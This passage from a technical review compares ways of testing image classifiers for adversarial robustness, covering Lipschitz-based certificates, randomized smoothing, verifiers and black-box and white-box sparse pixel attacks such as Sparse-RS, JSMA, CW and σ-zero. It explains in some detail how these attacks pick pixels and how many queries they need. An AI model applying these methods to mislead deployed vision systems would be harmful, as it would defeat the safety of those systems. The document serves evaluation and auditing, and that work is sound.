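For a continuous network, ℓ shrinks to zero. Suppose the input is a number x between 0 and 1, and the network's confidences are 1 − x for class A and x for class B, so its answer changes at 0.5. Between x = 0.49 and x = 0.51, the confidence in A falls by 0.02. Between 0.499 and 0.501, it falls by 0.002, and closer pairs give still smaller differences. No positive τ satisfies the condition, so the theorem never applies. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but the estimate is positive only because those images rarely include two just on either side of a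 boundary.

Wu and colleagues fix most of this. They use the correct covering radius and replace ℓ with the margin at each grid input, which takes one query to measure and is positive wherever one class scores higher than all the others. Their proof still leaves a smaller gap at the edge of the ball, because it assumes that all the corners of a cell lie inside the ball. For example, if a one-dimensional ball runs from 0 to 0.5 and τ is 0.3, its only grid inputs are 0 and 0.3. The point 0.5 is then 0.2 from the nearest grid input, although the covering radius is 0.15. Testing grid inputs up to one covering radius outside the ball closes this gap.

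### What the later theorem certifies

Neither founding paper mentions that the repaired theorem's condition almost never holds when the ball contains a failure, which is when a tester would want the error bound.

The argument is short enough to check by hand. Suppose the ball contains an adversarial example. Somewhere on the straight line from the original to that example, the network changes its answer, and because its confidences change continuously, there is a point b where the top two are equal. Some grid input α′ lies within the covering radius r of b. Whatever class the network gives α′, some other class has at least as much confidence at b. On the way from b to α′, the winning class can gain a lead of at most r times the sum of the two constants, so

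g(α′) ≤ r · (largest sum of constants)

The theorem's condition requires g(α′) to be at least this large. Both can be true only if the two sides are equal. Otherwise, no class boundary runs through a ball that satisfies the condition.

For example, suppose the search starts at x = 0 with τ = 0.3 on the network with confidences 1 − x and x. Each class has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the two constants add up to 2. The covering radius is 0.15, so every grid input needs a margin of at least 2 × 0.15 = 0.3.

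| Grid input | Class | Margin | At least 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.0 | yes |
| 0.3 | A | 0.4 | yes |
| 0.6 | B | 0.2 | no |
| 0.9 | B | 0.8 | yes |

The condition fails at 0.6, the nearest failure on the grid. The true boundary is at 0.5, so the grid's answer is off by 0.1, within the guaranteed 0.15, but the tester cannot use the theorem to learn that.

Reducing the step size τ does not make the condition hold unless the boundary lies exactly halfway between two grid inputs. With τ = 0.03, the grid inputs on either side of the boundary are 0.48 and 0.51, and the margin at 0.51 is only 0.02, below the required 0.03. With τ = 0.2, the boundary is halfway between the inputs 0.4 and 0.6. Both have a margin of exactly 0.2, so the condition holds, and the error is exactly one covering radius. A tester of a real network could not count on the boundary falling exactly halfway.

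Without the condition, the error can be large. For example, a different network might give the wrong answer only between 0.4 and 0.5. A grid with steps of 0.3 tests 0.3 and 0.6, where the network is correct, and so misses the failure.

The theorem can certify that a ball is safe, which gives a lower bound on the maximum safe radius, and a failure found by search gives an upper bound. In the example, with steps of 0.2, the theorem certifies every input up to 0.4 and search finds a failure at 0.6, so the radius lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Narrowing that range requires certifying inputs closer to the boundary, where the margins approach zero, so the steps must shrink too. For a picture of 784 pixels, halving the steps can multiply the number of grid inputs by about 10^236.

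Wicker and colleagues proposed a procedure of this kind, in which the tester reduces τ until either a grid input fails or the safety condition holds. They reported finding many unstable networks but not yet a safe one.

### Lower bounds from A\* and alpha-beta pruning

DeepGame searches the grid outwards from the original picture, raising a lower bound as it goes. When the players cooperate, it uses A\*, estimating the remaining distance as the picture's margin divided by the largest sum of constants. This estimate is admissible if the constants are correct.

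The program explores all pictures one move from the original, then all pictures two moves away, and so on. If it completes a level without finding a failure, Wu and colleagues take that level's distance as the new lower bound. They assume that all pictures on a level are equally far from the original.

That assumption suits L1 but not L2, which the paper uses for its main measurements. With steps of 0.1, three moves on the same pixel give an L2 distance of 0.3, while one move on each of three pixels gives about 0.17. Finding no failure within three moves therefore does not rule out failures within a distance of 0.3. The nearest picture that needs four moves has four pixels changed by one step each, at a distance of √4 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the tester can claim a radius of at most 0.2 after searching all pictures within three moves.

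The A\* score, which adds this estimate to the distance already travelled, has a related problem in L2, where it can overestimate the distance to a failure. Suppose the program has moved one pixel by 0.3, and the nearest failure requires moving a different pixel by 0.4. That failure is at an L2 distance of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 from the original, but the score can be as high as 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A\* might therefore report a failure at distance 0.6 as the closest. Combining the two parts as the sides of a right triangle, √(0.3² + 0.4²), avoids the overestimate, provided the program never reverses a change it has already made. In L1 the parts add up, so the original score is sound under the same condition.

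When player I competes, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a standard method for board games that explores both players' moves but skips those that cannot affect the result. It tracks alpha, the largest distance that player I can already guarantee, and beta, the smallest distance that player II can force in the current branch. It abandons the branch once alpha is at least as large as beta.

In the simpler game, all changes stay in one feature. The four features of the example picture need three, four, three and five changed pixels for a misclassification. The search of the first two features shows that player I can guarantee a distance of 4. In the third feature, the program finds a failure after three changes. Player I would never choose that feature, so the program skips the rest of it. In the fourth, it has to rule out every set of four or fewer changes before it can return 5.

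Pruning only saves time; the lower bound comes from ruling out all smaller changes in at least one feature. One feature is enough because player I can always choose it, whereas an upper bound on feature robustness in this simpler game requires a failure in every feature.

Both algorithms produce lower bounds on the distance to the nearest failure on the grid. Images between grid points may still fail at smaller distances, unless the margins and Lipschitz constants rule that out.

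### How far apart the measured bounds are

Wu and colleagues report upper and lower bounds for two pictures, both in L2 distance.

| Picture | Quantity | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4 (MNIST) | maximum safe radius | 2.84 | 0.012 | 237 |
| Ship (CIFAR-10) | feature robustness | 1.75 | 0.48 | 3.6 |

For the ship, the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75 over three iterations. The feature that seemed most robust changed from the fourth to the eighth to the ninth. Wu and colleagues also report that the lower bound for the fourth feature rose from 0.42 to 0.56. If so, the lower bound for the whole picture should be at least 0.56 instead of 0.48, because feature robustness is at least the value of any one feature.

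For the ship, the program worked on one of ten features at a time, so each search involved far fewer dimensions. The narrower range therefore does not show that feature robustness is easy to measure in general. In a separate test on the handwritten 4, Wu and colleagues allowed changes to between two and ten features while keeping the limits at 10 iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A\*. The bounds moved further apart as the number of dimensions grew.

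More computing time is a poor solution. An iteration of tree search on the digit typically took minutes. An iteration of A\* also took minutes at first, but could take hours once the tree had grown. Alpha-beta pruning took seconds to hours, depending on the size of the feature, although the program finished within minutes when the search ball was small enough.

Wu and colleagues describe the lower bound of 0.012 for the digit as a radius of absolute safety, but they do not give τ or the Lipschitz constants for this picture. The covering radius is 14τ. If τ was one brightness step (0.0039), the covering radius was 0.055, and subtracting that from a grid bound of 0.012 leaves no safe radius. A safe radius would remain only if τ were below 0.00086, less than a quarter of a brightness step, and a grid that fine has far too many inputs to check.

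The figure could still be correct without the search. If the original input's margin was close to 1 and the constants added up to no more than about 83, that input alone would guarantee a radius of 0.012. Without the constants, nobody can tell whether the search contributed to the bound.

### Why the constant usually requires the weights

All these certificates depend on a Lipschitz constant that is large enough. Wu and colleagues assume that the tester has one, and for that reason call their approach "mainly" black-box. They add that the constant need not be tight and that a loose one is easy to compute, though doing so easily depends on having the network's weights.

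The simplest method multiplies the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. The product is a valid constant but often very large. If ten layers can each double a change, the product is 2^10 = 1,024. With a sum of constants that large, a margin of 0.9 guarantees a radius of only about 0.0009. The network's actual sensitivity is usually much lower than the product, because the changes that one layer stretches most are seldom those that the next layer stretches most.

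*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews methods that tighten the product by comparing neighbouring layers, working out which neurons can switch on or off within a given ball, or solving an optimisation problem built from the weight matrices. However, computing the exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all networks. The review also corrects the constant for softmax, the function that turns scores into confidences, to ½ from the value of 1 used in some earlier work. Where softmax is the last step in the product, this correction halves the product and doubles the guaranteed radius.

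Queries alone can give only a lower limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, but a certificate needs an upper limit. If two pictures are 0.1 apart and the network's confidence in a class differs by 0.6 between them, the constant for that class is at least 6. More queries may reveal steeper changes and raise this figure, but they cannot rule out still steeper ones.

The best-known attempt to estimate the constant from samples is CLEVER, by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They prove that a network's answer cannot change within

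min over rivals j of (f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)) / L_j

where x₀ is the original, f_c and f_j are the scores of its class and of a rival, and L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. L_j is never larger than the sum of the two separate constants, so the radius can be larger than the one Wu and colleagues' estimate would give. It is also enough to know L_j inside a ball around the original, though the guarantee then stops at the edge of that ball.

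The proof is sound if L_j is correct, but CLEVER only estimates L_j. It draws random points in the ball, computes the length of the gradient at each, and uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum length over the whole ball from the largest lengths in the sample. This makes the method practical for large ImageNet networks. However, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports Goodfellow's objection that CLEVER gives only a statistical approximation of the lower bound, so it can't serve as a proof.

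Suppose a network's output changes gently almost everywhere but very steeply in a region that takes up a thousandth of the ball. A thousand random points would all miss that region about 37% of the time. If they do and the estimate is 10 when the true constant is 100, a margin of 0.9 seems to guarantee a radius of 0.09, while the true guarantee is 0.009. CLEVER also needs gradients. A black-box tester could approximate one by nudging each pixel in turn, which takes 785 queries per point for a handwritten digit.

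To keep the weights private, the developer could compute and publish a Lipschitz constant, or build the network from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, a type that Luo and colleagues describe. An outside tester could then use the certificates with queries alone, but would have to trust the developer's figure. Testing could show that the figure was too low if it happened to find a steeper change than the figure allows.

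### What random draws can establish

Queries alone can support a statistical bound on the failure rate. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 pictures independently at random from the ball, and the network classifies all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of such draws would fail. In general, the 95% confidence limit after m draws without a failure is about 3/m.

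Finding no failure in a random sample doesn't rule out adversarial examples. A dashboard photograph has 25,088 versions with one pixel turned fully black or fully white. After 3,000 random draws without a failure, as many as 25 of these versions could still cause one. An attacker needs only one such version and does not choose at random. The tester would do better to check all 25,088, which takes about eight times as many tests but shows whether any of them causes a failure.

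The rate also depends on how the tester draws the pictures. In 784 dimensions, nearly all the volume of an L2 ball is close to its surface. If the tester draws uniformly from the ball and the whole ball lies within the brightness limits, 99% of the pictures are more than 0.994 of the radius away from the original. The draws therefore give almost no evidence about failures near the original, which are the severe ones.

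The 3/m rule also does not apply to the plays of a tree search, because it requires independent draws from a fixed distribution and each play depends on the results of earlier ones. Since the search is designed to find failures, 3,000 plays without one may be more reassuring than 3,000 random pictures without one, but a tester cannot use them to estimate a failure rate.

Random draws can lead to a proper certificate if the tester is willing to change the system. In randomized smoothing, which Luo and colleagues include among the certification methods related to Lipschitz constants, the system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise smooths out sudden changes in the network's behaviour. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every dimension, if the network gives the same class to a share p of all possible noisy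 copies, the majority answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The noise plays the part of the Lipschitz constant here, so the tester needs no weights.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network classifies 3,000 noisy copies of a handwritten 4 as "4". With 95% confidence, p is at least 0.999. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77. We can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the smoothed network has no adversarial examples within 0.77 of the image, although the same number of draws could not rule out even one for the original network.

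This guarantee applies to the voting system, and the network on its own may still fail at a much smaller distance. The system also has to classify many noisy copies of the input for every answer, and because those copies are a random sample, the vote can occasionally come out wrong. At σ = 0.25, the noise typically moves a digit by an L2 distance of about 7, more than twice the distance of the adversarial example that Wu and colleagues found for their handwritten 4. With this much noise, a network that never saw noisy pictures in training may classify too few of the copies correctly for the vote to be useful.

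## How the results compare with white-box methods

Finding no failure is more reassuring if the search usually finds failures where they exist. One way to judge this is to run the search and a white-box attack, which can follow the network's gradients, on the same pictures and compare how many pixels each has to change. Both founding papers do this, mainly with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW).

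### How JSMA and CW choose pixels

JSMA builds up a change from nothing. It computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class score changes with each input value. Raising an input value is useful if it raises the score of the target class t and lowers the other scores taken together. The attack gives input value i the saliency

S(i) = (∂Z_t/∂x_i) · |sum of ∂Z_j/∂x_i over all other classes j|

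where Z_j is the score for class j. The saliency is zero if the first factor is negative or the sum is positive. Suppose raising three pixels changes the target's score at rates of 2, 3 and 1, and the other scores combined at rates of −1, +1 and −4. Their saliencies are 2, 0 and 4, so JSMA prefers the third. It pushes the chosen pixels to the end of the scale, recomputes the table and repeats until the class changes. It never takes back an earlier choice.

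CW starts by changing many pixels, then undoes the changes it doesn't need. It uses gradients to find a misclassified picture at a small L2 distance, and estimates how much each pixel's change contributed. It then restores the pixels that contributed least, keeps them fixed, and solves the L2 problem again with the rest. When it can no longer cause an error, it returns the last misclassified picture it found. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change few pixels, classes this as pruning an L2 solution. Repeating the optimisation makes CW slow, but it lets the remaining pixels compensate for those that were restored.

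### The 2018 comparison

Wicker and colleagues ran their game-based search on 1,000 randomly chosen images from each of two datasets and compared the average L0 distances with published figures for the two white-box attacks.

| Dataset | Game | CW | JSMA-F | JSMA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.1 | 8.5 | 17 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 5.8 | 25 | 20 |

JSMA-F computes the Jacobian from the network's final confidences, and JSMA-Z computes it from the scores before normalisation. Wicker and colleagues conclude that the game-based search beats JSMA by a significant margin but does not beat CW.

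The table cannot support either conclusion, because Wicker and colleagues copied the figures for CW and JSMA from Carlini and Wagner's paper, so those attacks were not tested on the same network and images as the game. Any attack needs fewer changes on a more fragile network, and the table doesn't show which network was more fragile. The distances also depend on the implementation. The original JSMA paper reported an average distance of 40 on MNIST, about twice the figure for either optimised version in the table.

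The CIFAR-10 results are also in different units. CW's 5.8 is in pixels, while the other figures are in dimensions. With three dimensions per pixel, the game's 9 dimensions equal about three pixels, so comparing both in pixels could reverse the result.

Wicker and colleagues also present the one-minute limit as short, reporting that JSMA needs several minutes per image and CW ten times as long as JSMA. These times varied, as the distances did. When Wu and colleagues ran both attacks for their extended paper, JSMA averaged about three seconds on MNIST and CW about 17 seconds.

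### The rerun on shared networks

Wu and colleagues ran six tools on the same two networks, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and excluding any that the network already misclassified. Each tool had up to ten minutes. They measured every distance as a number of pixels, including those for CIFAR-10.

| Tool | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
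| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame needed to change 14% fewer pixels than CW on MNIST and 19% fewer on CIFAR-10, without using gradients. But it used grey-box features and inadmissible A\*, so this result is not evidence about SIFT or Monte Carlo tree search. SafeCV, the original black-box tool, needed to change about four times as many pixels as CW on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. It changed fewer pixels than JSMA on both datasets but took longer.

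DeepGame's advantage seems to come from ranking pixels by their effect on the network rather than by how much they stand out in the picture. It adapted this sensitivity ranking from L0-TRE, a tool for estimating robustness in L0 distance. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE needed slightly fewer pixels than DeepGame and was 20 times faster. On MNIST, it was 24 times faster but needed nearly twice as many pixels. By number of pixels changed, the two tools placed first and second on CIFAR-10 and first and third on MNIST.

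With close to 1,000 MNIST pictures, DeepGame's lead of about one pixel over CW is too large to be due to chance. The settings are more likely to have biased the comparison. Wu and colleagues capped CW at 100 iterations, and it used only about 17 of its 600 seconds, so a longer run might have closed the gap. JSMA is a targeted attack, and they ran it against every wrong class. If its reported distance is an average over those classes, it overstates the distance an untargeted attack would need. On CIFAR-10, SafeCV could only turn pixels white, so it could not find any failure that needed a darker pixel.

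The table also omits success rates. Its averages cover only the adversarial examples each tool found, so a tool that failed on the hardest pictures would look better than one that succeeded on them by making many changes. Both networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 99.83% of its training pictures correctly but only 78.30% of its test pictures. The ranking may not hold for larger or more robust networks.

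The DLV row may be a better guide to the original game than the SafeCV row. This line of work grew out of DLV, which began as a white-box verifier, but Wu and colleagues ran it in a mode called "sift_twoPlayer", which uses tree search and apparently doesn't use the deeper layers. Its MNIST average of 13.02 is close to the 14.1 reported in 2018. Its CIFAR-10 average of 3.52 pixels is about 10.6 dimensions, compared with the 9 reported in 2018. According to *SafeCV*'s documentation, the two-player version for these datasets was to come in a later release, so Wicker and colleagues may have used DLV's code for their own table. If so, the SIFT-guided game tied with CW on CIFAR-10 and needed 1.8 times as many pixels on MNIST, but took about ten times as long on both.

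### Random search overtakes the early white-box attacks

Sparse attacks change few pixels, but by any amount. One of the earliest query-only examples, the one-pixel attack, uses evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate changes, each a position and a colour, and replaces candidates with new combinations that mislead the network more. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes its successors, which place patches by reinforcement learning, rearrange a few pixels of the picture, or choose replacement pixels by Bayesian search.

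*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the most influential successor, is simpler than any of these. It starts by choosing k pixels at random and setting every channel of each to 0 or 1. At each step it restores some of these pixels, changes the same number of new ones chosen at random, and queries the network. It keeps the swap if the correct class's lead over the runner-up shrinks, and otherwise reverses it. The number of pixels per swap falls as the search goes on. The attack needs the network's scores, but no gradients or image features.

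Croce and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs and two standard networks. The table gives the share of photographs that each network misclassified when an attack could change 50 of the 50,176 pixels, including those it misclassified before any attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD₀ | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
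| JSMA-CE, estimated gradients | black-box | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| JSMA-CE, exact gradients | white-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |

PGD₀ follows the gradient and then keeps only the largest changes. JSMA-CE is a faster variant of JSMA. Sparse-RS beat both with at most 10,000 queries per photograph. JSMA-CE did better with gradients estimated from queries than with exact ones, which was early evidence that the exact gradient is a poor guide to which pixels to change.

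When Croce and colleagues let Sparse-RS change up to 150 pixels, it succeeded on every photograph that VGG-16 had classified correctly, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. Wicker and colleagues published four images that VGG16 misclassified after their search changed 113 to 287 pixels. The comparison is loose, because the two versions of the network differ slightly and Wicker's sample is only four images. But Sparse-RS picked pixels uniformly at random and did at least as well as the SIFT-guided search appears to have done, so the case for using image features is weaker than it was in 2018.

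### Better white-box attacks

Gradient methods improved in turn. The L0 distance is awkward for them because it counts changed values, and a count jumps from 0 to 1 without any slope to follow. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

L0(δ) ≈ sum over i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where δᵢ is the change to input value i. With σ = 0.001, the value they use, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient descent can now reduce the count while it looks for a misclassification. After each step the attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the picture is misclassified and lowers it otherwise, so it alternates between shrinking the change and restoring the error.

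Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with Sparse-RS on several networks. Here the limits count dimensions instead of pixels.

| Network | Dimensions allowed | σ-zero succeeds | Sparse-RS succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 24 | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 24 | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 changes | 100 | 98.5% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 100 | 99.7% | 89.3% |
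| ImageNet, most robust network in the comparison | 100 | 78.8% | 45.9% |

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. σ-zero's advantage was largest on two of the robust networks. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat all the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 settings and lost to another white-box method in the other. In their own MNIST results, though, Sparse-RS was slightly ahead on one network when the limit was 24 dimensions.

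Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries in this test, a fifth of its budget in the original experiments. Cinà and colleagues chose that number to match σ-zero's 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the network, and call it a lower limit on the queries Sparse-RS needs to converge. They also ran both attacks for longer and report that σ-zero remained competitive. They caution against treating Sparse-RS as a direct competitor, because it works without gradients.

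They also cite AttackBench, an open-source benchmark of more than 100 gradient-based attacks, in which σ-zero outperformed all other implementations of L0 attacks. Some of the same researchers created AttackBench, and because it ranks gradient-based attacks, it cannot show how they compare with query-only ones.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* later reported a different result. On a set of CIFAR-10 networks, it found that the networks still classified between 1.8 and 5.8 times as many pictures correctly under σ-zero and PGD₀ as under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), the current standard test for this kind of robustness. sAA runs two versions of a white-box attack called sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, and counts a picture as broken if any of the three succeeds. The comparison limited how many pixels an attack could change. σ-zero treats each colour channel as a separate input and tries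 to change as few inputs as possible, so it may spread its changes over more pixels than it needs to.

### When gradients mislead

A black-box search can beat a white-box attack when the gradient is misleading or zero. Suppose a network rounds every brightness value to one of ten levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient then leaves the pixel unchanged, and the network looks robust even though turning that pixel white might change the class. Researchers call this gradient masking. A search that turns the pixel white and checks the output doesn't use the gradient, so it can still find such a change.

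AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness to input changes bounded in L2 or L∞ norm, combines gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to misclassifying it.

Access to a network's weights is sometimes of little help because computing the gradient takes too much computer time. Croce and colleagues used Sparse-RS to test two MNIST classifiers whose weights were public. Each classifier makes a prediction by running 50 steps of an optimisation, repeated 1,000 times. Earlier researchers had evaluated them only with black-box attacks because computing gradients through the whole process was impractical. With changes to 12 pixels, Sparse-RS caused errors on 55% and 51% of 100 test digits, compared with 31% and 28% for the best earlier attacks.

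Sparse attacks have a further problem with gradients even on ordinary networks. A gradient describes tiny changes, and a sparse attack typically pushes a pixel to the end of its scale. Suppose the correct class's lead depends on the new value v of one black pixel as

m(v) = 0.3 − 0.5v + v²

At v = 0 the slope is −0.5, so extrapolating from the gradient suggests that turning the pixel white will lower the lead to −0.2 and make the network misclassify the image. The real lead at v = 1 is 0.8, so the change makes the network's answer more secure. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the prediction for a single pixel can be wrong by up to λC/2, where C is the number of channels and λ limits how fast the slope can change. Here λ is 2 and C is 1, so the bound is 1, which is exactly the prediction error in this example.

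The same paper measures the size of this problem in practice by changing single pixels partway through a search and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. On five ImageNet networks, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. On two networks trained against sparse-PGD, it was −0.29 and −0.13, so choosing pixels by gradient tended to pick the wrong ones.

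Accordingly, sparse-PGD left 75–84% of pictures correctly classified on those last two networks, while Sparse-RS left 35–61%. Over all 12 CIFAR-10 networks, Sparse-RS beat the better version of sparse-PGD on seven and lost on five. On ImageNet, with 50 pixels allowed, Sparse-RS lost to one version of sparse-PGD on three of five networks. Knowing the weights therefore gave no reliable advantage to an attack that followed the gradient at every step.

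The gradient still contains useful information, and the paper's own attack, GRS, uses it more cautiously. GRS works like Sparse-RS, except that it uses the gradient to make some pixels more likely to be chosen and to set whether each channel is pushed up or down. It then queries the network and keeps the swap only if the actual result improves. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS came within one percentage point of sAA or beat it, with less than half of sAA's maximum computation. Checking each swap with a query mattered more than any other part of the design. When GRS accepted every swap without checking, it failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the pictures.

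White-box attacks do better at designing patches. A patch can contain hundreds of neighbouring pixels, and gradients work well for adjusting that many values together, whereas choosing a few pixels is mainly a problem of trying combinations. Croce and colleagues compared their query-only patch attack with a white-box one on VGG-16. For patches of 20 by 20 pixels and any wrong class, the black-box attack succeeded on 87.8% of photographs and the white-box attack on 98.3%. For patches of 40 by 40 pixels and a fixed target class, the figures were 72.7% and 99.4%, even though the black-box attack had 50,000 queries.

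### How many queries a search needs

For a simple enough network, the cost of doing without gradients can be calculated. Croce and colleagues analyse a linear model with d inputs, each either 0 or 1. With the weights, an attacker can read off the k most useful inputs at once. Without them, measuring every input's effect separately takes about d queries. Sparse-RS can be cheaper because it settles for good inputs instead of the best. If it swaps one input at a time and has to end with k inputs from among the m most useful, the expected number of queries is less than

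(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

For a photograph with 50,176 pixels and k = 50, this limit is about 3,000 queries if any of the best 5,000 pixels will work, and about 33,000 if only the best 500 will. Random search therefore needs few queries on a fragile network, where many pixels are useful, and many more on a robust one. Real networks are not linear, but the larger gaps between σ-zero and Sparse-RS on some robust networks fit this pattern.

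A second calculation helps to explain the weak results of the original game. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives the example of a 1,024-pixel picture in which 50 pixels are helpful. The attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds once ten of those are helpful. A search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. A search that continues from the last change whether or not it helped, and has no information about which pixels are helpful, succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

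Random play in the game is closer to the second kind of search, because the players ignore whether each change brings them closer to an error. The search uses the results of finished plays, but only to guide the moves recorded in its tree, which are few compared with the dozens or hundreds in a long play.

This suggests a simple fix for a tester who can see the network's scores. During random play, the program could keep a change only if it narrowed the correct class's lead, and otherwise undo it and draw again. It would still use the features and the tree to choose where to look first. Nobody has reported testing this version of the game, but GRS performed much worse when the same check was removed.

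Other query-only attacks save queries by restricting the shapes they try. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) cover parts of a picture with thin coloured rectangles that look like scratches. At each step, the program tries 25 random strokes and adds the best one. Once the strokes cover enough of the picture, it replaces a stroke whenever a new one works better.

| Network | Photographs misclassified | Average queries |
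|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 176 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 1,131 |

These figures are for 500 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 10,000 queries and strokes covering about 2% of the picture, or 1,000 pixels. This coverage is a batch average, so the strokes can cover more of some photographs. On ResNet-50 the attack took 0.22 seconds per photograph, against 22.5 seconds for a rival attack that evolves irregular patches. Like the game-based search, the attack groups pixels into regions before it searches, but its regions are random and it uses the network's scores to choose which to keep.

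### What verifiers do with the weights

The clearest advantage of having the weights is that they make it possible to prove that no failure exists. A verifier can follow a whole range of pictures through the network at once, while a black-box tester would have to cover the same range with queries. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and the permitted changes keep a between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.2 and 0.3. Its output then lies between 0.5 and 0.8 for every picture in the range. The verifier uses this as the input range for the next layer and continues to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the whole range is safe.

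The ranges are often wider than they should be. If a later neuron subtracts two values that both equal a, the result is always 0, but a verifier that has kept only the ranges computes a range of −0.1 to 0.1. After many layers, such errors can prevent the verifier from certifying a safe picture.

Wu and colleagues describe several ways around this, all of which need the weights. Fast-Lin and CROWN enclose each neuron between straight lines, which preserves some of the links between neurons. DeepZ and DeepPoly also compute an enclosure layer by layer. Solver-based tools use exact constraints instead. Such a tool can narrow down the maximum safe radius, as far as its running time allows, by trying a radius, then halving it if the solver finds a failure or enlarging it if the solver proves there is none.

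Wu and colleagues argue that DeepGame has an advantage over the enclosure methods because it keeps improving both its upper and lower bounds and needs only a Lipschitz constant. The enclosure methods can fail to certify a picture without showing that it is unsafe. But the experiments compare DeepGame only with tools that search for failures, and its upper bound for the handwritten 4 was more than 200 times its lower bound. A single good lower bound may be more useful than a very small one that keeps improving.

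Verifiers also have trouble with sparse changes, because an attacker could choose any pixels. For a dashboard photograph, a tester could let one pixel take every possible colour, try to certify the result, and repeat this for all 12,544 pixels. Success would rule out every one-pixel failure, including those that need a shade of grey, which a black-box check of fully black and fully white pixels would miss. For two pixels, the tester would have to certify nearly 79 million pairs, because knowing the weights removes the need to try every colour but not the need to consider every combination of pixels.

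### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor who tests someone else's network depends on what the developer is willing to share, and each kind of access allows different tests.

| What the auditor receives | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Labels | the original game, random sampling |
| Scores | Sparse-RS, STROKE, inadmissible A\* |
| Gradients as well | JSMA, CW, σ-zero, GRS |
| Weights | all of these, verifiers and a proven Lipschitz constant |

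Researchers who favour query-only tests argue that such tests match what an outsider can do. Gupta and colleagues point to cloud services that let customers send pictures and see the answers, where each query takes time and costs money, and the provider may limit the number of queries. *SegPAR* (2026) makes the same case for attacks that see only labels. It applies them to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and reports results competitive with white-box sparse attacks. Croce and colleagues consider strong black-box attacks an important part of any robustness assessment, even when the weights are available. Querying also tests the system that people use, including any resizing or compression before the picture reaches the network, whereas the weights given to an auditor might not be the version in service.

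Cinà and colleagues argue for white-box access because they want to know how a network performs in the worst case. They warn that weak attacks make a network look more robust than it is, which creates a false sense of security and holds back better defences. On the most robust ImageNet network in their comparison, 54% of pictures withstood changes to 100 dimensions under Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, with 2,000 queries. Under σ-zero, a white-box attack, the figure was 21%.

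An auditor who relied only on gradients could also overestimate a network's safety. On the two networks trained against sparse-PGD, testing with that attack alone would have suggested that at least 75% of pictures were safe, but Sparse-RS broke between 39% and 65% of them. An auditor with the weights can run both attacks, while one without them is limited to queries. The good results of black-box attacks are therefore a reason to include them in every audit, but they don't justify withholding the weights from an auditor who wants to know the worst case. Queries may be enough if the audit concerns only what a customer could do through a public service, but the result wouldn't cover attackers who have obtained the weights.

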